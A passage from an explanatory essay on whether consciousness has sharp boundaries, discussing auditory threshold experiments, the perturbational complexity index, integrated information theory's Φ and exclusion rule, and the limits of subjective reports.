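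The split might have come from deciding what to report, since choosing an answer is all-or-none. So in another session, the same people heard the vowels without having to respond. The split remained, although the P300, a well-known brain response, disappeared. Now and then the researchers asked what was on the listeners' minds, and 19 percent of the answers were "the sound". Brain activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after the vowel predicted when people would give this answer.

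This is good evidence that a human brain tends to settle into one of two states after a faint sound, but it doesn't show that there is an exact threshold between them. A pencil balanced on its point will end up on one side or the other, but it passes through every angle on the way down. The brain likewise takes time to reach its high state, and during that time it may be indeterminate whether the person hears anything. The researchers compared their models in windows of 30 milliseconds, which is long enough for a neuron to fire several times. Schwitzgebel also notes that some experiments have found brain activity partway between the usual conscious and nonconscious patterns.

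### Losing consciousness altogether

The listeners in these experiments were awake throughout. Someone who missed a vowel still heard the noise and saw the screen, so even a sharp change from "unheard" to "heard" would not be a change from no experience to some. Sleep and anesthesia are closer to the removal series in this respect.

*Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness* (2014) argues that consciousness as a whole is either present or absent. On this view, a drowsy person is less awake and her experience has less content, but she isn't less conscious. This is a philosophical argument, like the comparison with a dimmed lamp, not a finding about how people fall asleep.

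In 2013, Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index, a way to measure the change. A magnetic pulse stimulates a small area of the brain, and EEG records the activity that follows. A computer then compresses the recording, as it might compress a photograph. In an awake brain, the pulse sets off a complicated sequence of activity in many regions. In deep sleep, it produces a simpler wave, which compresses more easily. The index runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more complicated responses.

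Healthy people scored between 0.44 and 0.67 when awake and between 0.12 and 0.31 in deep sleep or under anesthesia. Some patients with brain injuries scored between those two ranges. Patients in a minimally conscious state, who show only limited and inconsistent signs of awareness, scored between 0.32 and 0.49. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on 150 people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been having experiences. A cutoff of 0.31 sorted all of them correctly, including people who had been dreaming.

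This makes the index useful to doctors, but the researchers chose the cutoff because it separated clear cases. A number of hairs could likewise separate 150 clearly bald men from 150 clearly hairy ones. Nothing in the index jumps at 0.31, and someone who believes in borderline experience would look for examples among the patients in the gap. But their scores don't show that it is indeterminate whether they have experience, because a person with a score of 0.35 might have a definite but very simple experience.

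### A theory that gives every system an exact value

The index grew out of neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which assigns each system a quantity called Φ (phi). *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?* (Mørch, 2018) explains Φ in terms of information and integration. A system has a lot of information, in the theory's sense, if its present state reveals a lot about its previous and next states. The theory measures integration by how much of this information would be lost if the system were divided in two and every connection running from one half to the other were cut. Φ is the loss from the least damaging cut.

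A computer might contain as much information as a brain, but its signals often travel in only one direction, so it could be cut somewhere with little loss. Neurons in the cerebrum constantly affect one another, so a cut anywhere there would lose a great deal. Mørch notes that the theory can explain why the cerebellum seems to produce no experience although it has more neurons than the cerebrum, and why people lose consciousness during some seizures while their neurons remain very active.

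In their 2014 account of the theory, Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi describe a "minimally conscious" photodiode, a light detector connected to a second element that feeds signals back to it. A simplified version shows why the feedback matters. Element A copies the state B was in a moment ago, and B does the same with A. Each is either on or off, so the pair's present state reveals both earlier states, or 2 bits of information. Cutting either connection loses 1 bit, so by this simple count Φ is 1 bit.

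If we remove the connection from B to A, B still copies A. But a cut from B to A now loses nothing, because there is no connection there to cut, so Φ is zero. Removing either element has the same result. We can also weaken the connection gradually by making it less reliable. If it copies correctly with probability $r$, it carries

$$1 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

bits, and this is also the value of Φ as long as the other connection works perfectly.

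| Connection from B to A | Φ in bits |
|---|---|
| Always copies correctly | 1 |
| Correct 90 percent of the time | 0.53 |
| Correct 60 percent of the time | 0.03 |
| Correct half the time, or missing | 0 |

The full theory uses a more complicated measure, which is also zero for a network whose signals never return to where they started. In this example, Φ decreases smoothly and reaches zero only when A's state is independent of B's.

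The theory nevertheless implies that experience has sharp boundaries, because of a rule called exclusion. A system has its own experience only if its Φ is higher than that of any of its parts and any larger system it belongs to. This offers a solution to the problem of the many. A brain and the same brain minus one atom overlap, so at most one of them can have experience. A drawback is that whether something has experience depends on what it is part of.

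Suppose that a whole brain has a Φ of 12, each hemisphere has a Φ of 10, and a surgeon gradually weakens the fibers between them. According to the theory, there is one experience while the whole brain's Φ stays above 10. When it falls slightly, from 10.01 to 9.99, that experience ends and each hemisphere has its own. Removing a single particle could similarly bring a whole system's Φ below that of one of its parts. The theory therefore implies an exact point at which experience passes from one system to another, even though Φ itself may fade gradually.

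Under integrated information theory, very simple things can also have experience. Mørch quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch's remark that "even simple matter has a modicum of Φ". An isolated proton might have a little Φ because it contains three quarks that affect one another. The theory doesn't settle what happens if the last particle is an electron, because it defines Φ only for systems made of separate elements. One proposed extension of the theory to physics gives an isolated electron some Φ, but Mørch points out that other extensions might not.

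Many critics consider this closeness to panpsychism absurd, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a more damaging objection in 2014. He showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain, even if it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Someone who already trusts the theory may agree with him, but for everyone else Aaronson's result is a strong reason to doubt that Φ measures consciousness.

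Calculating Φ for a brain is also practically impossible. A network of $n$ elements has $2^n - 2$ one-way cuts between two parts. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which gives about $8 \times 10^{90}$ cuts, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Researchers instead use substitutes such as the complexity index, but the success of these substitutes doesn't confirm the exclusion rule or the exact boundaries it implies. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium tested predictions of integrated information theory and the workspace theory in 256 people, and some of each theory's main predictions failed. Neither theory has enough support to establish that experience has a sharp boundary.

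### What people can't report

A person can report an experience only if it is available to the parts of the brain that control speech and action. Researchers call this availability "access", and experience may sometimes occur without it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) found that people who said they hadn't noticed an unexpected object could still tell something about its location, color and shape. As a group, they were also too reluctant to say they had noticed it. In *Effects of Rhythmic Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation in the Alpha-Band on Visual Perception* (2022), people who reported "no experience" of a faint target were still right about it 70.9 percent of the time. They may have processed the target unconsciously, or had a slight experience that they didn't think worth reporting.

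The wording of the scale makes this harder to settle. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023) shows that the description of the lowest rating mentions both having no impression of the stimulus and merely guessing the answer, so a rating may partly measure confidence. Someone who gives the middle rating of a "brief glimpse" may also mean either of two things: they have a lesser degree of awareness, or they are fully aware of a blurry image. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that no current method can tell these apart. Only the first would be awareness that comes in degrees, and even that would not necessarily be a borderline case of experience.

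People can draw opposite conclusions from the same recording. In the vowel experiment, brain activity grew gradually at first and split in two later. Sergent and colleagues think the early activity comes before awareness, so they conclude that awareness begins with the split. Someone who thinks local activity in sensory areas is enough for experience could say that the experience of the vowel began before the split, and that only the ability to report it was all-or-none.

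Reports are even less useful with anesthesia. Researchers usually count patients as having been unconscious if they remember nothing on waking, but a patient who had a faint experience and immediately forgot it would give the same answer as one who had none.
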